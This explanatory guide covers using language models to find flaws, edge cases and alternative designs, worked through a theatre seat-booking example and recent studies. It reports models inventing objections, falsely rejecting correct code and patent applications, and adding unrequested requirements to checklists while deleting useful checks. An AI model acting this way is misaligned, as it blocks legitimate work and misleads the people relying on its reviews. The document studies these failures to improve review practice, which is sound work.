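# Using generative models to find objections, test cases and alternative designs

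## What a model does when asked for objections or alternatives

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use such models to answer questions and write code, and also to examine existing work by finding flaws in a plan, inventing an input that breaks a program, or proposing another design. A model can list ten objections to a design in seconds. It is harder to tell whether they are different objections or one objection reworded ten times, and the list's usefulness depends on how many are distinct.

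### How a model writes a list

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses everything in its context (the instructions, the document under review and whatever it has already written) to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Google's generative AI glossary uses the term "auto-regressive" for these models because each prediction depends on the model's own earlier ones.

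The fifth objection on a list depends on the first four, because they are already in the context when the model generates it. A new session (a separate conversation with the model) contains nothing from earlier ones, so the objections in those sessions don't influence its list.

The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose a list of risks for a ticket-selling system opens with "The biggest risk is", and the next word is "concurrency" (two customers acting at once) with probability 60%, "payment" with 30% and "refunds" with 10%. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Over ten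 fresh sessions, the chance that no list names refunds as the biggest risk is about 35% at temperature 1, 80% at 0.5 and 12% at 2.

A higher temperature makes a rare objection more likely to appear, but it does the same for every other unlikely token, including wrong ones, and it does little for an objection whose probability is close to zero. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token each time, so the output hardly varies. *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want*, a newsletter guide for developers, describes this setting as only "nearly deterministic".

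On several current models, the user cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature from any request that uses reasoning (text that the model writes for itself before it answers), and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be switched off. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. To get a different set of ten objections from these models, the user has to change the prompt or the rest of the context.

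Training shapes the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Anthropic notes in its documentation that a model at this stage is not inherently good at following instructions. It might well continue a request for objections with more requests. Post-training on example answers and human preferences makes a list of objections the likely continuation.

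A model asked for objections produces them whether or not the work has anything wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) required their model to write a critique even of a perfect answer, but they could first use a separate yes/no question to decide whether to ask for one. An ordinary request to "find the problems" leaves that question out. Post-training can also concentrate a model's outputs on a few typical answers, an effect called mode collapse.

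Researchers often compare the meanings of outputs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, that a model calculates from each text. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and a smaller angle between two arrows indicates more similar texts. "Two customers can buy the same seat" and "simultaneous purchases may cause double-booking" share no words, yet their arrows should point in nearly the same direction. The measure is rough, since the arrows for two texts on the same topic can also point in similar directions when the texts make opposite claims.

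### Three things to ask for

Take a team that is designing a booking system for a theatre. The system must not sell a seat twice. The team's draft works as follows:

1. A customer picks a seat, and the server reads that seat's record in the database.
2. If the record says "free", the server changes it to "held" and starts a ten-minute timer.
3. The customer pays through an outside payment company.
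4. When the company confirms the payment, the server marks the seat "sold" and emails a ticket.
5. If ten minutes pass without a confirmation, the server sets the seat back to "free".

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work and where. The reviewer (the model, with its prompt and tools) might write: "Because steps 1 and 2 are separate operations, two customers who click at the same moment can both read 'free' before either change reaches the database, and both will pay. A single command that changes the record only if it is still free would prevent this."

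A good critique is important and true, and its stated reason must be true as well as its verdict. If the reviewer had rejected the flawed draft by wrongly claiming that ten-minute timers are illegal, its verdict would have been right, but the critique would have helped nobody. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of models that review code for computer chips, labels such explanations "spurious" and counts them separately.

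Critiques are easiest to trust when a reader can check them immediately. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a model's critique of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced the inputs 35 and 21 and showed that the function would reach 14 and 21, then keep calling itself with those same values forever. It then proposed a repair, and the repaired function passed its tests.

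Critiques vary in importance, and Saunders and colleagues had people grade each one from minor to critical. A critique that the theatre's email does not mention the cloakroom may be true but minor, and nine like it can make a reader miss the one about steps 1 and 2.

An edge case is an unusual but valid input or situation in which a design may fail. In the theatre example, Anna takes seat F12 at 12:00:00 and pays at 12:09:50, but her bank is slow. At 12:10:00 the timer runs out and the seat becomes free. Ben takes it at 12:10:05. Anna's confirmation arrives at 12:10:20, so the server marks the seat sold and sends her a ticket. Ben's confirmation arrives a minute later, and he gets a ticket for the same seat. The repair to steps 1 and 2 does not prevent this, because step 4 never checks whose hold it is completing.

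This case is good because it is valid (banks are sometimes slow) and causes a failure. Confirming the failure requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. For the theatre, it is enough to count the tickets per seat, since any count above one is a failure.

Generated test cases are often invalid. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. These reasons included unstated requirements, extreme inputs that the specification did not require the program to handle, and assumptions about input types that were stricter than the real ones. A test that books row minus three is invalid in the same way if the seat map offers only real rows. When the system under test is an AI, the search for failures is called red-teaming and the inputs are called attacks, but a valid case must still be an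 input that a user can send and that makes the system misbehave.

An alternative design has to work, and it has to differ from the designs already being considered. For the theatre, a model might propose: "Put every request for a given performance into one queue, and let a single process handle them in order. Only that process may change seat records. When a payment confirmation arrives, the process checks who holds the seat, and refunds the payment if the hold has passed to someone else." This removes the simultaneous access that caused the first problem, whereas the draft allows that access and includes steps to handle the conflicts. The drawbacks are that a single process limits speed, and sales stop if it crashes. Shortening the timer from ten minutes to eight would only change a setting in the old design.

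*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the same two standards to creative work in general, which must be both good and different from what exists. Unlike truth or validity, difference can only be judged by comparing an item with others. The queue is new compared with the draft, but it is a repeat if the team already has two queues on its list. Whether variety is welcome also depends on the request. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that answers to a factual question should converge, while answers in a brainstorm should vary. If ten sessions all report the gap between steps 1 and 2, they have found only one flaw, though their agreement may add some confidence that the gap is real. Ten sessions that all propose a queue have likewise produced only one alternative.

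### When finding a flaw is easier than avoiding it

Asking a model to criticise its own work is known as self-critique. Saunders and colleagues consider the objection that a model able to recognise a flaw would not have made it, and answer that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They compare this to the distinction in computer science between checking a solution and finding one.

One of their test problems gives a logical formula with nine variables, made up of many short clauses, and asks for values that make every clause true. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible assignments, and finding one that works may take a long search. A reviewer can refute a proposed answer by pointing to one false clause. *Rubric Curriculum RL* likewise makes the general point that producing a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one does not. *The Future of Facts* (2026)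 draws a parallel with human memory, where psychologists have found that recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct support from mathematics. Models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. That difference matters more here than the accuracy of the judgments alone, because a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were.

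Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a problem has many correct answers, a producer needs only one of them, while a checker must judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones. For example, a safe booking system is easy to produce if one clerk with a paper seating plan is enough, but deciding whether someone else's intricate design, with its timers and retries, is safe can be much harder.

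Whether a reviewer can find a flaw depends largely on whether it has access to the evidence. Another problem in Saunders and colleagues asks for 505,579 plus 900,050, and the proposed answer is 1,505,629. A reviewer can find the error using only what is on the page, by redoing the column where 5 and 9 make 14 and seeing that the second digit should be a 4. The error may also have occurred by chance, in which case a second attempt will probably give a different answer.

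Suppose the theatre's team believes that the payment company sends each confirmation exactly once. The design document says so, and every step in it is consistent with that belief. In fact, the company resends a confirmation whenever it gets no reply, and the server issues another ticket each time. If the reviewing model also tends to treat confirmations as unique, asking it again will not help much, because each answer is drawn from the same mistaken probabilities.

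A different model may share the habit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. To expose the assumption, you would need outside information, such as the payment company's manual, a test against its real service, or a colleague who has dealt with it before.

### Counting right and wrong objections

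Suppose the theatre's full design document records 40 decisions, of which 10 are flawed and 30 are sound. A reviewer objects to 8 of them, and 5 of the objections are right and 3 are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Also known as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | real flaws found ÷ all real flaws | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% | recall, sensitivity |
| False-flag share | wrong objections ÷ all objections | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% | one minus precision |
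| False-rejection rate | sound items judged flawed ÷ all sound items | 3 ÷ 30 = 10% | false-alarm rate |

Repeated objections can lower the detection rate without changing the false-flag share. If the five right objections had all described the same flaw in different words, the reviewer would have found only one flaw, and the detection rate would have fallen to 10% while the false-flag share stayed at 37.5%.

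The false-flag share and the false-rejection rate count the same mistakes but divide by different totals, and researchers call both the "false-positive rate". In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use the term for the share of a reviewer's flags that are clearly false, counted on papers into which they had planted no errors. This false-flag share was below 10% for most of the systems they examined. In *MultiVer*, a study of a system that looks for security holes in code, Rajan (2026) uses the term for the share of repaired programs that the system wrongly flagged. This false-rejection rate was 85%. The false-flag share on the same programs was about 51%, which is the figure to compare with the one from Zubeldia and colleagues, if such different tasks can be compared at all.

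The 51% depends on the test set, in which about half of the programs were vulnerable. If only one program in ten were vulnerable and the system behaved as before, it would flag about 83 of every 100 vulnerable programs and 765 of every 900 sound ones. Nine flags in ten would then be false, although the false-rejection rate would still be 85%.

Papers can also use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive result, so rejecting correct code is a false positive, while Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive result and call the same mistake a false negative.

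## Writing the critique request

The theatre's team can write a critique request of one sentence or several thousand words. The wording of the request affects the detection rate and the false-flag share, and wording that improves one can worsen the other.

### Three lengths of request

Zubeldia and colleagues measured this on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They had a model plant 357 errors in copies of the papers. Citation errors misreport a cited paper, numerical errors make numbers inconsistent, mathematical errors make a formula wrong, and "general" errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. For example, one subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, a clear one changed −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one split a whole into 40% and 75%.

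Every paper had three altered copies, nearly all with four errors each, to measure the detection rate, and a clean control copy to measure the false-flag share. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers rechecked 132 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had accepted a detection that the researcher rejected. The false-flag shares are less certain, because the models that judged the flags on clean copies disagreed much more often and nobody checked their verdicts by hand.

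Twelve reviewer systems took part. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code each worked once with a short prompt and once with a long one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can open files and run programs, and it used Opus 4.7 here. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and SKEPTHICAL, which the researchers built. Two of the public reviewers, small models trained specially for the job, found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

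The short prompt was a 27-word request for a journal referee's report. The full prompt had 5,946 words on what to look for and how to look for it. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also tried a concise prompt of 471 words, which lists the four types of error with a brief example of each but omits the detailed method. Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false-flag share, in per cent.

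| Reviewer | Field | Short (27 words) | Concise (471) | Full (5,946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 19.3 | 53.3 / 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5 / 8.7 | 68.9 / 17.1 | 61.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9 / 7.0 | 20.9 / 27.3 | 37.3 / 5.6 |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8 / 7.4 | 53.1 / 16.7 | 61.0 / 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 43.9 / 5.9 | 65.9 / 10.9 | 72.2 / 11.5 |
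| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9 / 9.2 | 76.1 / 21.4 | 81.1 / 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11.1 / 3.5 | 48.9 / 21.4 | 51.1 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34.4 / 7.4 | 66.7 / 12.0 | 73.3 / 6.8 |

Newer versions of all three models have since come out, so the differences between columns matter more than the absolute figures. Most of the improvement in detection came from naming the types of error. The other 5,500 words of the full prompt added little for Claude Opus 4.7 in astrophysics and lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate there by 7.6 points, although they helped Gemini a good deal. Their main benefit in astrophysics was fewer false flags. The false-flag share rose to between 17% and 27% with the concise prompt and fell back to between 3% and 6% with the full prompt. In machine learning, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Code had clearly lower false-flag shares with the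 full prompt than with the concise one.

Most of the extra false flags in astrophysics concerned mathematics. With the short prompt, the models raised almost no objections to the mathematics, so few could be false. When the concise prompt told Gemini to look for mathematical errors, its detection rate for them in astrophysics rose from 2.4% to 40.5%, but it also reported many that did not exist. Across the stronger systems, the judges found 30% of mathematics flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. A team that asks for mathematical errors should plan to recheck every one reported.

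A list can also draw attention away from problems it covers less well. On general errors in astrophysics, Gemini's detection rate fell from 26.7% to 11.1% with the concise prompt, and Claude Code's fell from 44.4% to 33.3%. Both rates rose in machine learning, so this doesn't always happen, but adding a final line that asks for any other serious problems takes little effort.

The share of flags that are false can rise even as the number of false flags falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the full prompt, 9 of them false. The share rose from 9% to 13%, but a reader had three fewer false flags to dismiss.

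The error types on a list can come from mistakes people have already seen. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label emails in which Apache Software Foundation members discussed whether software projects had succeeded. One researcher examined 60 labelled emails for each of six topics and found that the model repeatedly made two mistakes, ignoring exclusions in a topic's definition and mistaking a debate about a criterion for a use of it. The team wrote a critique prompt that defined both mistakes and ran it on the four topics with the most wrong labels. On the two worst topics, the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, rose from 0.55 to 0.79 and from 0.52 to 0.69.

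To prevent excessive rejection, their prompt also included the rule that a label should be accepted if any reason for it is sound, even if another is wrong. Without this rule, the reviewer tended to reject labels when just some of the reasons were sound, and it sometimes did so even with the rule. An earlier version with a rigid decision tree worked less well, apparently because the model had so many slots to fill that it neglected this overall judgment.

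### Yes/no checklists

A checklist turns the request into questions such as "Does the server check whose hold a payment completes?" The work usually passes only if every answer is yes. The reviewer can no longer choose what to look at, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the questions.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with reports on the security of invented cloud-computing accounts. They had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew that 24 of the reports were correct and 48 contained one flaw each. One set of checks was written by hand and had six questions per account. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other set, which had up to twelve.

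The hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports and the model's checks passed 2 to 8%. Both complete sets of checks caught every flawed report, so they would have scored the same on a test that counted only caught flaws. Changing the model that applied the checks, or turning the list into a paragraph, moved these figures by only a few points.

The model's questions were reasonable. One was whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access to a folder of payroll files. That is good advice, but the task was to report weaknesses, not recommend repairs, so a correct report failed for leaving it out. A question about a backup payment company would be similar for the theatre. A backup might be useful, but a design without one can still avoid selling any seat twice.

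A long checklist can reject many sound designs even if each question is fairly good. Suppose that each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of sound designs, and that these errors are independent. A sound design then passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the checklist rejects about 40% of sound designs. With twenty such questions, only about 36% would pass.

One remedy is to allow a single "no". The chance of exactly one false failure is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.32, so roughly 91% of sound designs would pass. Asgari and colleagues found that this change raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4% on one of the model's checklists. But a design with a serious flaw also passes if only one question detects it. For double-booking, the team would be better off keeping the strict rule and removing weak questions.

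Judging models can also miss flaws when they are given no specific checks. When they were asked only whether a report was correct, they passed every correct one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that had left out a planted weakness. The share of flawed reports caught was 52% with two hand-written questions, 74% with four and 100% with six, and the added questions didn't cause any more correct reports to fail.

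Telling a model what makes a good check does not help much. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, asked for checks that were valid, that separated good answers from bad ones and that different judges would apply consistently. The resulting checks picked the better of two answers 48.4% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the request. Testing candidate checks on sample answers helped slightly more, but 17.84% of the checks selected that way were invalid, so candidates had to be screened for meaning first. Screening and testing together raised accuracy only to 49.9%.

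Asking the model to improve its own checklist can make the checklist too strict. Asgari and colleagues had models review checklists for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. In one run, Opus revised the hand-written checks, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, mainly because Opus had added requirements for advice on repairs.

The researchers also started from a checklist that had been revised using 36 reports labelled correct or flawed. It included an open question about whether the report had missed any other real weakness. Opus called this "the vague completeness check" and removed it for nearly every account. At first, the checklist caught every report with an omission its author had not anticipated, but after four rounds it caught 25% in one run and 8% in another. Across all such experiments, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that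 no other check caught, and only 2 had ever contributed to failing a correct report.

The model's own test reports didn't expose the problem, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard. The checklist gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 such tests but failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed to more than 80%. All the models that wrote, revised and applied checklists were versions of Claude, so other models may not share the preference for repair advice. With other models too, it is probably sensible to let the model delete or merge checks, and to use labelled examples to decide on any additions it proposes.

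### Working out which checks to keep

To decide whether a check earns its place, Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the checks that produced it. The rule comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for sharing a result among the players who contributed to it. It can be derived with three checks for the theatre:

- A: Does one operation both confirm that a seat is free and hold it?
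- B: Does the server check whose hold a payment completes?
- C: Does the design name a backup payment company?

Suppose a flawed design gets "no" on checks A and B and "yes" on C. If we start with an empty checklist, which passes everything, and add the three checks in a random order, the verdict changes to "fail" as soon as we add A or B. A comes before B in three of the six possible orders (ABC, ACB, CAB) and after B in the other three, so each gets half the credit. C gets none because it never changes the verdict. If all three answers were "no", each check would come first in two of the six orders and get a third of the credit. In general, when *k* checks fail a design, each gets 1/*k*.

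On a flawed design the share counts as credit, and on a sound one it counts as blame. Here are four designs:

| Design | Checks answered "no" | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, flawed | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, flawed | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3, flawed | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, sound | C | 0 | 0 | 1 (blame) |

The credits are about 1.83 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.33 for C, which add up to 3, the number of flawed designs caught. Removing C would let the sound design pass, and all three flawed designs would still be caught. Removing A would let design 1 through.

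Removing B wouldn't change any verdict either, because none of these four designs has the late-payment flaw alone. But it would be a mistake, because B covers that case. A low score may mean only that the examples never tested the check. In the experiments, the scoring rule likewise let models delete the open question about other weaknesses, because only one report per account depended on it. The researchers' best safeguard combined the scores with a ban on changing any check that came from a person or from labelled examples.

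A model can answer even a good question incorrectly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers with people's on 2,458 yes/no checks. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on requirements that the work met and its accuracy on those it did not, so guessing gives 50%. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents at work. Models made some errors by accepting partial evidence and others by adding conditions that the question didn't state.

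Asking several questions at once made little difference on the research reports. Every model tested did worse on the coding records once a request contained four or five questions, often by ten points or more. Those records were about seven times as long, with the evidence scattered through them. One request with several questions is probably fine for the theatre's five steps, but separate requests would be safer for the full source code. Taking the majority of three to five answers also helped, but further votes added little because they cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

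### Making the reviewer use its tools

A reviewer with tools can run a calculation or open a cited paper, but it may not do so unless the prompt requires it. With the short prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than the same model without tools (28.8% against 36.7% in astrophysics). Zubeldia and colleagues checked the records of the astrophysics runs and found that Claude Code had only read each paper and replied, without writing any scripts, although it could have.

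With the full prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts, and its detection rate rose to 61.0%. Compared with the same model and prompt without tools, its detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical ones. The cost per paper rose from about $0.33 to $1.73, and the time from 1.4 to 8.7 minutes.

Encouragement alone did not always work. The full prompt recommended a program for symbolic mathematics, but Claude Code never used it. Claude Code also had access to the website that hosts many of the cited papers, but never opened any of them. SKEPTHICAL makes checking cited papers compulsory. It selects up to ten important claims that rest on citations, downloads the cited papers and has a model judge whether the relevant paper supports each claim, using only that paper. A second pass looks for up to three more suspicious claims.

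In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found 46.7% of the citation errors, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, while Claude Code with the full prompt found 60.0% without compulsory retrieval. The researchers suggest this was because more of the machine-learning errors were obvious to anyone who knew the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and because the models seemed to know that literature better. Compulsory retrieval is most useful where the model knows little about the subject, as it would with the manual of a small payment company.

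SKEPTHICAL also combines models from three companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Its overall detection rate in astrophysics was 70.6%, close to the 68.9% for GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt, but it had far fewer false flags, at 2.8% compared with 17.1%. Its main weakness on citations was that it never selected some of the altered claims for checking. A team that makes a check compulsory should therefore also specify what to check, for example every statement about the payment company.

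Systems with similar scores often found different errors. In astrophysics, the correlations between systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 means identical finds and 0 means no more overlap than the two detection rates would produce by chance. SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code with the full prompt, two of the three strongest systems, had a correlation of 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on numerical errors, of which they found 80% and 91% respectively. If their misses are close to independent, both would miss only about 2% of numerical errors. A list from the second system would therefore add real errors that the first missed, as well as repeats.

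### A request for the booking system

The following prompt puts these results to work on the theatre's five steps. The reviewer should receive it in a fresh session.

> Below are the five steps of a seat-booking system and the payment company's manual. The system must never sell a seat twice, and everyone who pays must receive a ticket or a refund.

The two requirements give the reviewer a standard, so it is less likely to invent its own. The request includes the manual so that the reviewer can find false assumptions, such as the one about confirmations. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested a model on written engineering requirements and found that it almost always missed the incorrect or unnecessary ones.

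> Look for problems when two customers act at once, when a message arrives late, twice or never, and when a step contradicts the manual. Then report anything else that would break either requirement.

This is the short list of error types, which accounted for most of the improvement in detecting errors in the scientific papers. The last sentence is meant to keep the critique from narrowing, as it sometimes did with the list.

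> For each problem, give the step number and copy the exact words that are wrong. If something is missing, say where it belongs.

A precise location lets a reader check the objection quickly and see when two objections concern the same flaw. If the objection quotes the document, a program can also search for the quotation. SKEPTHICAL does this for some of its numerical findings and discards any whose quotation is not in the paper. A false quotation is a good reason to ignore an objection, though an accurate one doesn't prove that the objection is right.

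> Give a sequence of events, with times, that leads to the failure. Use only events that the steps and the manual allow.

The steps are the evidence, because a reader can follow two customers through them and see whether both end up with seat F12. "There may be timing problems" could describe almost any booking system. The second sentence of the request rules out invalid cases.

Asking a model to explain its objections can make it reject more correct work. In Farrag's study of code review, asking for an explanation as well as a verdict raised the false-rejection rate from 10.6% to 14.0%, and asking for a repair too raised it to 16.0%. The models accepted almost no faulty programs under any of the prompts, so the extra work had little benefit. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, richer prompts had a larger effect on GPT-4o, increasing its rejections of correct programs on one set of problems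 from 184 to 451. Explanations are still worth requesting because the theatre's team needs them to check the objections. The team can ask for repairs later, once it knows which problems are real.

> Call a problem critical if a seat is sold twice or someone pays and receives nothing. Call it major if staff would have to correct a booking by hand, and minor otherwise. List critical problems first.

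Severity needs a definition because models use scales differently. When Asgari and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 5 and counted a report as passing only if it got top marks, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. Defining each severity level by its consequences leaves less room for such differences. It also keeps a serious problem, such as a double-booking, from being overlooked among many minor remarks.

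> Describe a test that would show the failure, and state what result would prove you wrong. If you can run code, run the test and include its output.

With a test, the team can confirm the objection without relying on how convincing it sounds. The last sentence requires the reviewer to use its tools, since having them may not be enough. Someone should still check the session's record to see that the test ran.

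> If a step meets both requirements, do not comment on it. If you find no problems, write "No problems found" and stop.

This line gives the reviewer an alternative to inventing an objection. *PatRe* (2026), a study of models that examine patent applications, found that the models often made up conflicts with earlier inventions to reject applications that deserved approval.

Telling a model that it may find no problems helps only up to a point. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) prompted small models to point out a false assumption only if a question contained one. A Llama model objected to 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also to 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% and 78% respectively, so its objections didn't help to identify the false assumptions. Larger models may do better. The team can test its own reviewer by giving it a design that has run for years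 without trouble and counting the problems it reports.

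## Who should review: the same session, a fresh one or another model

The theatre's team could request a critique from the session that wrote the draft, a fresh session with the same model, or a different model. Using the same session takes the least effort because the draft and the team's instructions are already in the context.

### Draft, critique and revision

Self-critique usually runs as a loop:

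1. The model writes a draft.
2. The user, or a program acting for the user, asks what is wrong with it.
3. The model writes a critique.
4. The user asks for a revision that deals with the critique, and the model writes one.
5. The loop returns to step 2 with the new draft. It ends when a critique reports no problems, or after a set number of rounds.

Madaan and colleagues published this loop in 2023 as Self-Refine. It needs no outside feedback or specially trained critic. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared Self-Refine's way of checking answers with that of Chain-of-Verification. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about the facts behind its answer, then answers them without seeing the original answer. For the theatre, one question might be "How many times can a payment confirmation arrive?" Hiding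 the original answer should keep it from influencing the replies, but the detection rate rose only from 55% to 59%, and the false-rejection rate did not change.

A revision can also break work that was correct, which programmers call a regression. Suppose a share *p* of drafts are correct, and the loop fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *r* of the correct ones. The share of correct drafts then changes by (1 − *p*)*f* − *pr*, so it rises only if *p* is below *f*/(*f* + *r*).

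Samanta and colleagues measured both rates on eight open models and six sets of reasoning problems. In their version of the loop, the model looks for the first wrong step in its solution and starts again from just before it. The loop fixed 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones, so it breaks even for a model that is right about 73% of the time (0.108/0.147). At those rates, a model that is right 60% of the time would gain 2 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time would lose about 2.4. The rates differ between models and tasks, but a more accurate model always has more right answers that a careless review could break.

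### Correcting without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, recount this result and the criticism that some gains reported in earlier work had depended on an oracle, which supplies the correct answers. A program that asks for a revision only when an answer is wrong never reopens a right one, so *r* in the formula above is zero and accuracy cannot fall. A team reviewing a new design has no list of correct answers to compare it with.

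Stav and colleagues returned to the question in June 2026 with newer models and a wider range of tasks. The models received no outside feedback, and their combined results on every benchmark improved after revision. The table shows some individual results, as percentages of all the problems in each set.

| Task | Model | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
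| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |

Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on the formulas, which are easy to check, and made few correct answers wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers about as often as it changed right ones to wrong, and its score fell by half a point.

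The researchers also had two models rate the parts of the hard-reasoning benchmark by how easily an answer can be checked. Revision helped more on the parts that were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It tended to bring little or no gain on film recommendations, which scored low on both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning needed. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because checking an answer step by step gives a model some of the feedback that Huang and colleagues' models lacked. In the theatre's case, the model can do this by following two customers through the five steps, whereas the question "Is this design robust?" gives it nothing to test.

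Some of the improvement may come from trying again. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as taking several answers and choosing the most common. An experiment in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) also supports this explanation, though its models are old. A model can evidently replace a wrong answer without having identified the mistake, since Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems but fixed 29% of them when asked to check and correct its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and fixed 27%.

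A model reviewing its own answers can also miss so many mistakes that its approval is weak evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. A second attempt raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The temperature was 0, so the gain did not come from random sampling. But the model approved 68% of its wrong answers. It also approved 98% of its right ones, so an objection from it would still deserve attention.

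Samanta and colleagues found a different problem with running more rounds. As the loop went on, models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. This is partly because a right answer leaves the loop as soon as the model recognises it, so the ones that remain are those it has trouble recognising. Each extra round gives the model another chance to change them to wrong ones.

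### The same mistake under another name

Models correct some mistakes more readily when the mistakes appear to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone makes the difference. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about a problem. They kept only the cases in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the control version, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the others, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory entry. The audit instruction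 was the same each time, and another model judged whether the reply named and rejected the claim.

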